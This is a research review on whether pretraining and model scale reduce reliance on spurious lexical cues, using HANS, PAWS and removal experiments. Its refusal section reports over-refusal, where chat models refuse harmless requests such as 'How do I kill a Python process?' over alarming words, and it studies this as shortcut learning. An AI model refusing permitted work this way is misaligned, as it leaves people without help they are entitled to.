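# Whether pretraining and model scale reduce reliance on spurious lexical cues

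## The question and how reliance on surface words is measured

A language model is a neural network that learns from text. Many of its tasks involve picking one answer from a short list, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions ask the same thing, or whether to answer a request or refuse it. A model can often pick correctly without using the meaning of the text, because some word or pattern of words usually appears with one of the answers in its training data. Such a surface feature is called a spurious cue because it does not determine the answer. A decision rule that relies on a spurious cue is a shortcut. A model that uses a shortcut can score very well on ordinary test questions, where the cue still usually predicts the right answer, but fail on text where the cue points to the wrong one.

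Some errors seem to come from shortcuts, where a model responds to the words in a text rather than its meaning. For example, a classifier (a model that sorts texts under labels) has to decide whether "The artist mentioned the senators" follows from "The senators mentioned the artist". It wrongly answers "entailment", meaning yes. The two sentences contain the same words but reverse who mentioned whom. In another example, a programmer who wants to stop a program that has hung asks a chat model "How do I kill a Python process?", and the model refuses to answer because of the word "kill".

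Whether models rely less on surface words as they grow and learn from more text depends partly on whether the misleading cue is in the fine-tuning examples, the safety-training data or the prompt. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and the result is a base model. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples for a task, such as labelled sentence pairs. Post-training covers everything after pretraining that turns a base model into a chat model, including the safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. *Large Language Models Can Be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) describes in-context learning as picking up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. This doesn't change the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). "Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of pretraining data,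 or both, and studies differ in which they vary.

### Two tasks and their training sets

Most of the early evidence comes from two tasks. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The usual training set is MNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from existing sources such as government reports, fiction and telephone calls. For each premise, a paid worker wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

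This procedure lets writers quickly produce a true sentence by reusing the premise, or a false one by negating it. Two of the corpus's sample pairs fit this pattern. For a premise about an air traffic controller who "received a third transmission", the entailed hypothesis changes little more than "received" to "got". For "Met my first girlfriend that way", the contradiction is "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". Over hundreds of thousands of pairs, high word overlap becomes associated with entailment, and words like "no" and "never" with contradiction.

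Paraphrase detection is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its standard training set is QQP, a collection of question pairs from the website Quora. QQP has about 364,000 training pairs, and 63% of QQP's pairs are not paraphrases, according to *GLUE*, a widely used collection of language tests (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). Word overlap is a cue here too, because two Quora questions that use exactly the same words usually mean the same thing.

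Both training sets also contain some counterexamples, in which the cue points to the wrong label. In one from MNLI, the premise "I don't care" contains every word of the hypothesis "I care" but contradicts it. Counterexamples are also called minority examples because they are rare.

### HANS, PAWS and the first result

An ordinary test set cannot reveal a shortcut because its examples carry the same cue as the training set. Researchers therefore build challenge sets from cases where a known shortcut gives the wrong answer. The best known is HANS, introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). It targets three related shortcuts. The first is to infer any sentence made up of words from the premise, as with the senators and the artist. The second is to infer any unbroken stretch of the premise, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced".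 The third is to infer any complete clause in the premise, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

McCoy and colleagues wrote thirty sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The shortcut gives the right answer in half the templates and the wrong one in the other half. "Neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment, which leaves two answers. Because of the even split, chance accuracy is 50%. A model that ignores its input and answers "entailment" with probability *p* gets a share *p* of one half right and 1 − *p* of the other, so its accuracy is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 for any *p*. A model that always applies the shortcut also scores 50%, because it is right on only the half where the shortcut works.

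The strongest model they tested was BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which is tiny by current standards. After fine-tuning on MNLI, it scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS, depending on the shortcut, it was right in 95 to 99% of cases where overlap pointed to the correct label, but in only 4 to 16% of cases where overlap pointed to the wrong one. It averaged about 55%, barely above chance. On pairs that only swap subject and object, it scored 0%.

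Difficulty alone does not seem to explain BERT's errors on HANS. People do find the sentences harder than MNLI, with crowdworkers averaging 76% on a sample and three linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so word overlap did not cause their errors. BERT was also capable of the task, since its accuracy on HANS rose to about 100% when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data. Some of that improvement probably came from memorizing templates, because BERT still scored 0% on certain passive sentences when the added data left those types out.

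The training data are a more likely explanation. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* reports that MNLI has 2,158 pairs with full overlap and entailment and 261 with full overlap but no entailment, a ratio of about eight to one. Even the 261 are weak evidence against the shortcut, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model can handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation.

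The same experiment also gave weak evidence that pretraining matters. Three older models trained only on MNLI got 1 or 2% of the misleading word-overlap cases right, while BERT got 16%. McCoy and colleagues said they could not rule out that BERT did better because it had seen much more text. The models also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't show whether pretraining caused the difference.

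*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests paraphrase detection in roughly the way HANS tests inference. Zhang and colleagues swapped words within real sentences, used a language model to keep only natural-sounding results, and had five people judge each pair. A typical item pairs "Can a bad person become good?" with "Can a good person become bad?" Training on QQP does little to teach a model to tell these apart, because QQP has only about 1,000 pairs with identical words, and 80% of them are paraphrases. After training on QQP, BERT scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions.

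Only 31.3% of the pairs in this part of PAWS are paraphrases, so a model that always answers "paraphrase" scores 31.3%, and one that always answers "not a paraphrase" scores 68.7%. BERT's 33% is therefore very close to the score from using only the shortcut. A score of 60% is above chance on HANS, but on PAWS it is worse than always answering "not a paraphrase". The test part has only 677 pairs, so differences of a point or two between models mean little.

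### Three measures of reliance

Studies report reliance on a cue in different ways, and the choice of measure can change whether larger models appear to rely on it less. The table below gives invented results for two models on an ordinary test of 1,000 pairs, simplified to two labels.

| Group | Pairs | Smaller model correct | Larger model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap, entailment | 400 | 320 (80%) | 392 (98%) |
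| High overlap, no entailment | 20 | 4 (20%) | 6 (30%) |
| Low overlap, entailment | 180 | 126 (70%) | 162 (90%) |
| Low overlap, no entailment | 400 | 340 (85%) | 384 (96%) |
| All | 1,000 | 790 (79%) | 944 (94.4%) |

Accuracy on the challenge set is the simplest measure. If the accuracies in the table carried over to a balanced set like HANS, which has equal numbers of high-overlap pairs under each label, the smaller model would score (80 + 20) / 2 = 50% and the larger one (98 + 30) / 2 = 64%.

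The gap is the model's accuracy when the cue points to the right label minus its accuracy when the cue points to the wrong one. For high-overlap pairs, the gap is 80 − 20 = 60 points for the smaller model and 98 − 30 = 68 points for the larger.

Worst-group error is the error rate in the group a model handles worst. For both models here, that group is the examples with high overlap but no entailment, so their worst-group errors are 80% and 70%. The measure comes from work such as *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019), which defines groups by combining each label with the presence or absence of the cue. The paper splits MNLI into six groups, by its three labels and by whether a negation word appears. BERT was right on 82.5% of test examples overall but only 65.7% in its worst group, a worst-group error of 34.3%. It had reached at least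 99.9% accuracy in every group on the training examples, so it had fitted the counterexamples it was shown but still did badly on new ones.

In the invented table, the larger model does better on challenge accuracy and worst-group error but has a larger gap. It improved everywhere, but more where the cue helps than where it misleads. Whether it relies "less" on the cue depends on the question. Someone who has to use the model cares about the errors. Someone asking whether scale eliminates this reliance also needs the gap, because challenge accuracy can rise just because a model gets better at the task. But the gap can also mislead, since a model that answers "entailment" to everything has a gap of 100 points without using overlap at all. The table includes low-overlap rows to detect this case.

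### From misread sentences to refused requests

The same scheme applies to refusals, with "refuse" and "answer" as the labels and an alarming word as the cue. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates a request's intent, which determines whether it is harmful, from surface features that often accompany refusal in safety data but do not determine harm, such as the words "exploit" and "vulnerability". On this view, a harmless request that contains an alarming word is a counterexample in the safety data, just as the pair "I don't care" and "I care" is one in MNLI.

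Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give some experimental support, though the cues they study are mostly innocent phrases that happened to occur in harmful training requests. They rewrote such requests to remove the harm and keep the rest, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. Before safety fine-tuning, a version of Llama 3 with few safeguards refused about 4% of these harmless rewrites. Afterwards it refused 71%, even with harmless examples in the training mix. It refused 45% of looser rewrites, but these differed further from the training requests in both content and wording, so the drop cannot be attributed to wording alone. Xue and colleagues then used 248 harmless requests of this kind as training examples in place of about 22,000 generic ones. Refusals fell on all five of their harmless test sets,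 but attacks on the model succeeded somewhat more often.

The standard test for refusals of this kind is XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, most of them built around words that look dangerous out of context, and 200 unsafe prompts made by slightly editing safe ones. For example, "kill a Python process" is paired with "kill a person". Because the alarming word appears in both prompts of such a pair, a model cannot use that word alone to decide which request to refuse.

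*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) defines the two rates that describe the results. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that it answers with unsafe content. Neither rate means much alone, because a model can avoid over-refusal by answering every request, including harmful ones.

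*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) attributes pretrained models' better challenge-set scores to their ability to generalize from a few counterexamples. The hypothesis to test is that if more pretraining and larger size strengthen that ability, and over-refusal comes from the same kind of shortcut, then a more capable model should over-refuse less than a weaker one after the same safety training, without complying with more harmful requests.

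The condition about training assumes that the safety data contains some counterexamples to learn from. Röttger and colleagues suspected that in the training data for Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, words like "killing" appeared almost only in unsafe requests. They offered this as a possible reason why it over-refused more than a Mistral model a tenth of its size, but they could not check because neither company had published its training data. Refusal also differs from MNLI in that developers partly choose how readily a chat model refuses, whereas they do not decide whether one sentence follows from another. Two companies with equally capable models may therefore choose different refusal rates.

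## Fine-tuning experiments that remove the counterexamples

If pretrained models do better on challenge sets because they can learn from a few counterexamples, deleting those counterexamples from the fine-tuning data should remove their advantage. Tu and colleagues tested this in 2020 on models that are now old and small by current standards. Their experiment is still some of the most direct evidence on how pretraining weakens a shortcut, because it changes the fine-tuning data and keeps the models the same.

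### Accuracy with and without pretraining

The experiment used four pretrained models and one without pretraining. BERT base (110 million parameters) and BERT large (340 million) were pretrained on 16 gigabytes of text. RoBERTa base and RoBERTa large have the same architecture as the two BERT models but were pretrained on about 160 gigabytes. The fifth model was BERT base with random starting weights, so it learned only from the fine-tuning data. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) with each of five random seeds, and kept the version from each run that did best on ordinary held-out examples. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

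| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, random weights | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, the model without pretraining scores at chance, and accuracy rises with model size and the amount of pretraining text. But 77% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that relies only on the shortcut would score 50%. In *Fighting Bias with Bias* (Reif and Schwartz, 2023), RoBERTa large fine-tuned on MNLI got 99.8% of the entailment half right but only 56.5% of the other half.

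On PAWS, pretraining barely helped. The pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6%, and the model with random weights scored 40.6%. That 40.6% probably doesn't reflect understanding, because a model that sometimes answers "not a paraphrase" for no good reason will usually beat the 31.3% it would get by using only the shortcut.

### The removal experiment

Tu and colleagues counted 727 training pairs in MNLI that, like the counterexamples in HANS, have full word overlap but no entailment. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, probably because they matched words differently. Either count is less than 0.2% of the roughly 393,000 training pairs.

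Tu and colleagues ranked the non-entailment pairs in MNLI by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. They deleted increasing numbers of the highest-overlap pairs and fine-tuned the models on the rest. As a control, they deleted equal numbers of randomly chosen training pairs. Random deletion did no harm. Deleting the high-overlap pairs lowered every model's accuracy on HANS, and at the largest deletion most of the pretrained models were near chance, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa large did slightly better than the others.

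The largest deletion removed 6.4% of the whole training set, although the paper describes it as 6.4% of counterexamples, which could be read as about 47 of the 727. In *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022), a talk by one of the paper's authors, the axis of the same chart is labeled "% training data removed", with steps at 0.1, 0.4, 1.6 and 6.4. The largest deletion was therefore about 25,000 pairs, or roughly a tenth of all the non-entailment pairs in MNLI. All 727 full-overlap pairs were already gone at the 0.4% step, which removed about 1,600 pairs. The near-chance result came only after many pairs with heavy but incomplete overlap were also deleted, so models seem to learn from those counterexamples too.

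The random control rules out the explanation that the models had less data. But deleting the counterexamples both removes evidence against the shortcut and makes the shortcut more accurate on the pairs that remain. With few or no counterexamples left, a rule based on overlap and a rule based on meaning fit the high-overlap training pairs about equally well. The experiment then measures which rule a model learns, and most of these pretrained models learned the shortcut. Pretraining made them better at learning from rare evidence, but it did not lead them to the right rule when that evidence was missing.

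Reif and Schwartz got a similar result with a broader deletion, without having to name the cue. They grouped the training examples by how a fine-tuned model represented them internally, and treated an example as a counterexample if its label was not the most common one in its group. Deleting these examples removed about a fifth of MNLI. RoBERTa large then got 2.9% of the misleading half of HANS right, compared with 55.7% after a random deletion of the same size. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples fell by only a couple of points. On the non-paraphrases in PAWS, accuracy fell to 4.9%, compared with 13.4% after random deletion.

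They also put some of the deleted examples back. Restoring 20% of them closed about half of the gap on a test set of counterexamples drawn from the original data, but restoring 70% still didn't close all of it. Two methods designed to reduce reliance on cues did little on the reduced data. They raised accuracy on MNLI's counterexamples from 50.5% to 51.4% at best, while training on the full set gave 71.9%.

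The scores within HANS also suggest that the counterexamples help. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI contradict only the most general of the three shortcuts that HANS tests, the one about shared words in any order. BERT base scored 75.8% on that part of HANS, 59.1% on the part about complete clauses and 52.7% on the part about unbroken stretches of the premise. RoBERTa base scored 88.5%, 70.0% and 63.9% on the same parts. Both models did best where MNLI had the most counterexamples. This is only a correlation, and the three parts may also differ in difficulty.

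### Why PAWS improves less

QQP also has 247 counterexamples, which are pairs of questions that use the same words but are not paraphrases. Tu and colleagues suspected that this was too few because PAWS is harder to learn. To check, they fine-tuned models on about 12,000 PAWS pairs and, separately, on the same number of HANS pairs. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but they improved slowly on PAWS and had difficulty reaching 90% even with the full set.

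HANS is generated from templates, so a model can master it by learning a few patterns. PAWS sentences are longer than HANS sentences (20.7 words on average, against 9.2) and have phrases nested more deeply (an average parse tree height of 11.4, against 7.5). BERT base and RoBERTa base both did worse on PAWS pairs that were longer or more deeply nested. The number of counterexamples a model needs seems to depend on how hard the correct rule is to learn, so a number that is enough for one cue may be far too small for another.

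Tu and colleagues then tried to help the model learn more from the same counterexamples through multi-task learning, in which one model trains on several datasets at once. The datasets share the main network, and each has its own final layer for choosing a label. For paraphrase detection, they combined QQP with MNLI, HANS and SNLI, an older inference dataset of 549,000 pairs. For inference, they combined MNLI with SNLI, QQP and PAWS.

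| Model | HANS, one task | HANS, several tasks | PAWS, one task | PAWS, several tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 62.5 | 68.2 | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa base | 74.1 | 72.8 | 42.6 | 51.7 |

Both models gained nine or ten points on PAWS, while accuracy on ordinary test examples changed by a point or less. On HANS, only BERT base gained. RoBERTa large, like RoBERTa base, scored slightly lower when trained on several tasks (75.7% against 77.1%), perhaps because it had already learned what it could from MNLI's counterexamples.

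Little of the PAWS gain came from the HANS pairs in the mix, which also discourage reliance on word overlap. Leaving them out lowered BERT's PAWS score only from 45.9% to 45.3%. Deleting 228 same-word non-paraphrases from QQP lowered it to 38.2%, whereas deleting 228 random QQP pairs lowered it to 44.3%. Deleting the 727 counterexamples from MNLI made little difference (44.3%, against 45.0% for random deletion). So most of the benefit of the extra 970,000 or so training pairs depended on 228 pairs in QQP, the target dataset. The extra data apparently helped the model learn from counterexamples already in QQP. All of these scores are below the 68.7% from always answering "not a paraphrase".

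### Models learn counterexamples late

During fine-tuning, BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI and QQP examples levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS and PAWS kept rising until around the tenth. Tu and colleagues found the same lag inside MNLI. They tracked non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap and found that accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for all held-out pairs. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. (Why a network fits exceptions last, and sometimes only by memorising them, is a matter for theory.)

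A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy stops improving will stop while the model is still learning the exceptions. Training for three or four epochs was normal at the time, so some of the early evidence that BERT relies on overlap may reflect short training as well as the model itself. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, fine-tuned BERT base on MNLI for three epochs. The model averaged 52% on HANS over ten runs and answered "entailment" for about 95% of the pairs. They note that training for more than ten epochs improves HANS accuracy significantly.

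Because models learn counterexamples late, researchers can also find them without knowing the cue. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, trained small, weak models and recorded which training examples the models "forgot". An example counted as forgotten if the model classified it correctly and later got it wrong, or never got it right. Their simplest model, which ignores word order, forgot 63,390 MNLI pairs. Among these, the two sentences shared fewer words in entailment pairs than in other pairs. The reverse is true in MNLI as a whole, which suggests that the forgotten pairs included unusually many counterexamples.

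Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT base on all of MNLI for three epochs, then on only the forgotten pairs for three more at a lower learning rate. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%. A second round on the same number of random pairs gave 63.6%, so extra training did not cause the gain. With QQP, the method raised accuracy on PAWS from 34.5% to 48.8%. In fact-checking, a model has to decide whether evidence supports a claim, but it can often guess from the claim alone. On two test sets that block this shortcut, the method raised accuracy from 57.7% to 61.0% and from 64.7% to 67.0%. It lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on MNLI and 1.9 on QQP. Larger models started higher and still gained. XLNet large, another pretrained model, rose from 76.1% to 83.1% on HANS and from 48.4% to 65.2% on PAWS.

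Some of the improvement on HANS may come from BERT answering "entailment" less readily rather than from better reading. After the first round, BERT could already partly separate the entailment and non-entailment examples in HANS, but only with a very high confidence threshold for "entailment". The second round lowered the best threshold to the usual 50%. On ordinary MNLI pairs with above-average overlap, it reduced accuracy on entailment from 89.9% to 85.1% and raised accuracy on non-entailment only from 85.5% to 86.9%.

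Counterexamples also don't work as a replacement for ordinary data. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained BERT only on the 17,748 pairs it had forgotten, it scored 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS, far below a model trained on the same number of random pairs. Mislabelled examples may be part of the problem, because a model tends to get those wrong too. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, tried a related method on GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model. They replaced some of its 10,000 training examples with ones it had misclassified, but accuracy on difficult test sets did not improve. When they inspected 50 of the added examples, they judged 54% to be mislabelled, against 4% in the original data. Training errors are probably less useful for finding counterexamples as models get stronger.

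Results on training length are hard to compare across papers. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' BERT base reached 62.9% on HANS after three epochs, about the same as the 62.5% that Tu and colleagues got with up to 20. The same model's results can also vary a great deal from run to run, as *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports for copies of BERT with similar ordinary test scores. The epoch-by-epoch curves are therefore better evidence for late learning than comparisons between papers, and averages over five seeds are only rough.

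### How far the result extends

Pretraining can give a model some ability to resist the overlap cue, which fine-tuning on data with almost no counterexamples then weakens. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested RoBERTa large without any fine-tuning. They placed a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and compared how likely the model was to fill it with "yes", "maybe" or "no". It scored 62.6% on HANS, though only 51.1% on MNLI. After fine-tuning on 512 examples per label, its MNLI score rose to 84.3% and its HANS score fell to 54.8%. At MNLI's usual rate, a sample of that size contains about three full-overlap counterexamples. Penalising large changes to the pretrained weights during fine-tuning kept HANS accuracy at 60.2% but lowered the MNLI score by 1.6 points.

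HANS may overstate how much fine-tuned models depend on overlap. A talk by He compares HANS with real high-overlap pairs taken from MNLI. RoBERTa large got 93.6% of the real non-entailment pairs right but only 56.2% of those in HANS, while BERT base got 82.5% and 12.9%. The HANS sentences contain constructions that are rare in MNLI, so a model can fail on them because it has not learned to use those constructions, and not only because it relies on overlap. This fits the removal experiment, in which models learn the exceptions that their training data cover.

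Results on one challenge set may also be a poor guide to results on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two families of models with up to 32 billion parameters on small inference datasets and tested them on seven other datasets, including HANS and PAWS. They asked whether a model that did better than expected on one test, given its accuracy on ordinary examples, also did better than expected on the rest. They found no consistent pattern, and results on the same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another.

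The removal experiment covered one task, with a smaller version for paraphrase detection, and its models were encoders, which are used to classify text rather than write it. The largest had a few hundred million parameters. Some newer evidence suggests that much larger models have the same weakness when counterexamples are scarce. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion on a small subset of MNLI. The models scored 92.0% and 92.8% on MNLI, higher than any model in the 2020 experiment, but only 39.2% and 45.1% on the misleading half of HANS. RoBERTa large, fine-tuned on all of MNLI, did better on that half. Although the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the larger models had both more pretraining and less fine-tuning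 data, it shows that a model with billions of parameters and high accuracy on MNLI can still rely on the shortcut.

Tu and colleagues' comparison only partly separates the effects of model size and pretraining text. Going from base to large added 8.9 points on HANS for BERT and 3.0 for RoBERTa, while going from BERT to RoBERTa added 11.6 points at the base size and 5.7 at the large size. This suggests text mattered at least as much as model size. But the comparison covers only two sizes and two bodies of text, and RoBERTa's developers changed the training procedure as well as the amount of text. Later experiments have tried to vary those two factors separately.

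## Experiments that vary the amount of pretraining and the size of the model

Researchers have to pretrain their own models on different amounts of text to isolate the effect of that amount. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia articles and self-published books. They compared these with the released RoBERTa base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

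### More pretraining text

Warstadt and colleagues built 20 tasks in which a model sorts sentences into two classes, and a surface rule and a grammatical rule fit the training examples equally well. The surface rule might be whether the sentence contains "the" or is in title case, and the grammatical rule might be whether the main verb ends in "-ing" or the sentence contains an adjective. In one task, every training sentence in the first class has both an "-ing" main verb and the word "the", and every sentence in the second class has neither. The test sentences have only one of the two features, so the model's answers show which rule it learned. The test sentences also come from different templates than the training sentences, which keeps a model from succeeding by memorizing templates.

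The linguistic bias score is the correlation, on these test sentences, between the model's answers and the grammatical rule's labels. It is 1 if the model always follows the grammatical rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule, and 0 if it follows neither. If the model gives each answer half the time, the score is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the share of answers that match the grammatical rule, so matching on 75% of the sentences gives a score of 0.5.

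A model could score low because it cannot detect the grammatical feature at all, so Warstadt and colleagues first trained each model on each feature alone, with no competing rule. Most models did almost perfectly, even those with little pretraining, but models with less than 100 million words of pretraining learned two of the four grammatical features poorly. The main results exclude the runs that failed this check.

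When both rules fit all the training data, the twelve new models mostly learned the surface rule. Only RoBERTa base learned the grammatical rule with some regularity, and it still often learned the surface one. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples (10, 30 or 100 in a training set of 10,000) with counterexamples to the surface rule, which are sentences where the rules disagree and the label follows the grammatical one.

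| Words of pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical rule begins to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Never fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly at 0% |

More pretraining reduced the number of counterexamples a model needed, which fits Tu and colleagues' explanation of the HANS results. Full-overlap counterexamples make up just under 0.2% of MNLI, which is within the range where the models pretrained on 1 billion words switched rules. But RoBERTa base sometimes used the grammatical rule with no counterexamples, whereas most pretrained models in the removal experiment fell to about chance on HANS. This may be because spotting an "-ing" verb is much easier than judging entailment, which also takes knowledge of word meanings and of the world.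 Warstadt and colleagues expect such higher-level features to need more pretraining data.

The result also depended on the cue. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, while title case was the hardest cue to overcome. When the cue was the word "the", RoBERTa base was the only model that usually learned the grammatical rule without counterexamples. This finding is the most relevant to lexical cues, but it concerns one very common word that has little meaning of its own.

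The models pretrained on 1 million words had 45 million parameters and all the others had 125 million, so the first step in the table changes both model size and the amount of data. The steps from 10 million to 1 billion words best isolate the effect of the amount of data because model size is fixed. The last step is weaker evidence because it relies on a single model, RoBERTa base, which was also pretrained on news and web text that the others lacked.

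### Larger models with the same pretraining text

BERT base and BERT large were pretrained on the same text, as were the two RoBERTa models, so comparing base with large within a family comes close to varying size alone. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) makes this comparison after one epoch of fine-tuning ("early") and after six ("late"), using the median of six fine-tuning runs for each model. Its HEUR score (short for "heuristic") is the gap measure applied to high-overlap examples. The table gives the results, in percent, for the part of HANS that tests reliance on shared words in any order. The last column is the average of the two accuracies, and chance for that average is 50%.

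| Model | Cue right | Cue wrong | HEUR gap | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, early | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 | 50.5 |
| BERT large, early | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 | 59.4 |
| RoBERTa base, early | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa large, early | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 | 90.6 |
| BERT base, late | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT large, late | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa base, late | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 | 87.4 |
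| RoBERTa large, late | 99.6 | 92.4 | 7.2 | 96.0 |

(The paper prints 4.2 for the last gap, but its own accuracies give 7.2.)

After one epoch, the gap was smaller in the larger model, by 30 points for BERT and 71 points for RoBERTa. The larger models were only one or two points more accurate on ordinary MNLI examples, so testing on those examples alone would have missed nearly all of the difference. RoBERTa large scored 96% on this part of HANS after six epochs. Reif and Schwartz's much lower score for RoBERTa large on the whole misleading half suggests that it did not do as well on the other two parts.

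The gap can shrink with little gain in accuracy, as it did for late BERT base. Between the first and sixth epochs, the model's gap fell from 93.7 to 18.5, but its average accuracy rose by only about two points. By the sixth epoch it had mostly stopped applying the shortcut, but it was close to guessing, since it answered "entailment" for 62.0% of the pairs where that was correct and for 56.5% of the pairs where that was wrong.

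The algebra shows why this happens. Let *a* be the share of entailment pairs that the model labels "entailment", and *b* the share of non-entailment pairs that it gives the same label. The gap is *a* − (1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − 1, and the average accuracy is ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2. The gap depends only on how often the model answers "entailment" to high-overlap pairs, so it is zero both for a perfect model and for one that guesses by coin toss. The average accuracy depends only on how well the model tells the two kinds of pairs apart.

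Bandel and colleagues also tested BERT models with 4, 11 and 41 million parameters. After six epochs, the models' gaps were 94.9, 28.4 and 37.1, so the gap didn't fall steadily with size. Their average accuracies were all between 49% and 53%, as was that of BERT base, which has 110 million parameters. Only BERT large clearly distinguished the two kinds of pair. More training may partly make up for smaller size, since Tu and colleagues' BERT base reached 75.8% on this part of HANS with up to 20 epochs.

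### Paraphrases and reading comprehension

Model size made much less difference on PAWS. For RoBERTa fine-tuned on QQP, the early gap fell from 84.4 for base to 76.0 for large, but the late gap rose from 68.2 to 70.9. For ELECTRA, which is pretrained to spot words that another network has swapped into a text, the early gap instead rose from 71.8 to 74.5 and the late gap fell from 54.4 to 51.7. Changes of two or three points are probably noise in such a small test.

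The gap can grow even when a larger model makes fewer mistakes. Late RoBERTa large beat RoBERTa base both where overlap helps (94.8% against 90.1%) and where it misleads (23.9% against 21.9%). Its gap grew because it gained more where overlap helps. The best model, late ELECTRA large, got 56.6% of PAWS right, less than it would have scored by always answering "not a paraphrase".

The result was clearer for reading comprehension. Bandel and colleagues took questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which some questions have no answer in the passage, and paid people to reword them so that they shared more words with the passage. The model had to decide whether the passage answered each question. When a question is unanswerable, high overlap wrongly suggests that the passage answers it. The early gap fell from 58.1 for ELECTRA small to 37.1 for base and 18.1 for large, while accuracy on answerable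 questions stayed at about 90%. The late gaps were almost the same, so increasing model size reduced the gap much more than training for longer.

Accuracy on the misleading questions rose from 31% to 71% with no loss on the others, so this improvement doesn't come from guessing. But accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions also rose, from 72% to 90%. Larger models may rely less on overlap because they are better at finding answers, so overlap is less often the best evidence they have. This explanation is harder to support for HANS, where accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed.

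### Whether the difference begins in pretraining

Bandel and colleagues suspected that larger models are better at learning from rare examples even before fine-tuning. To test this, they collected 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles newer than the models and ranked them by the average probability that three GPT-2 models assigned them. They then compared perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on the most and least probable fifths.

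BERT large had 4% lower perplexity than BERT base on the probable sentences (2.4 against 2.5) and 15% lower perplexity on the improbable ones (9.5 against 11.2). For RoBERTa, the differences were 8% on the probable sentences and 33% on the improbable ones. These results support the idea that the larger models are better mainly on unusual text and that this advantage comes from pretraining.

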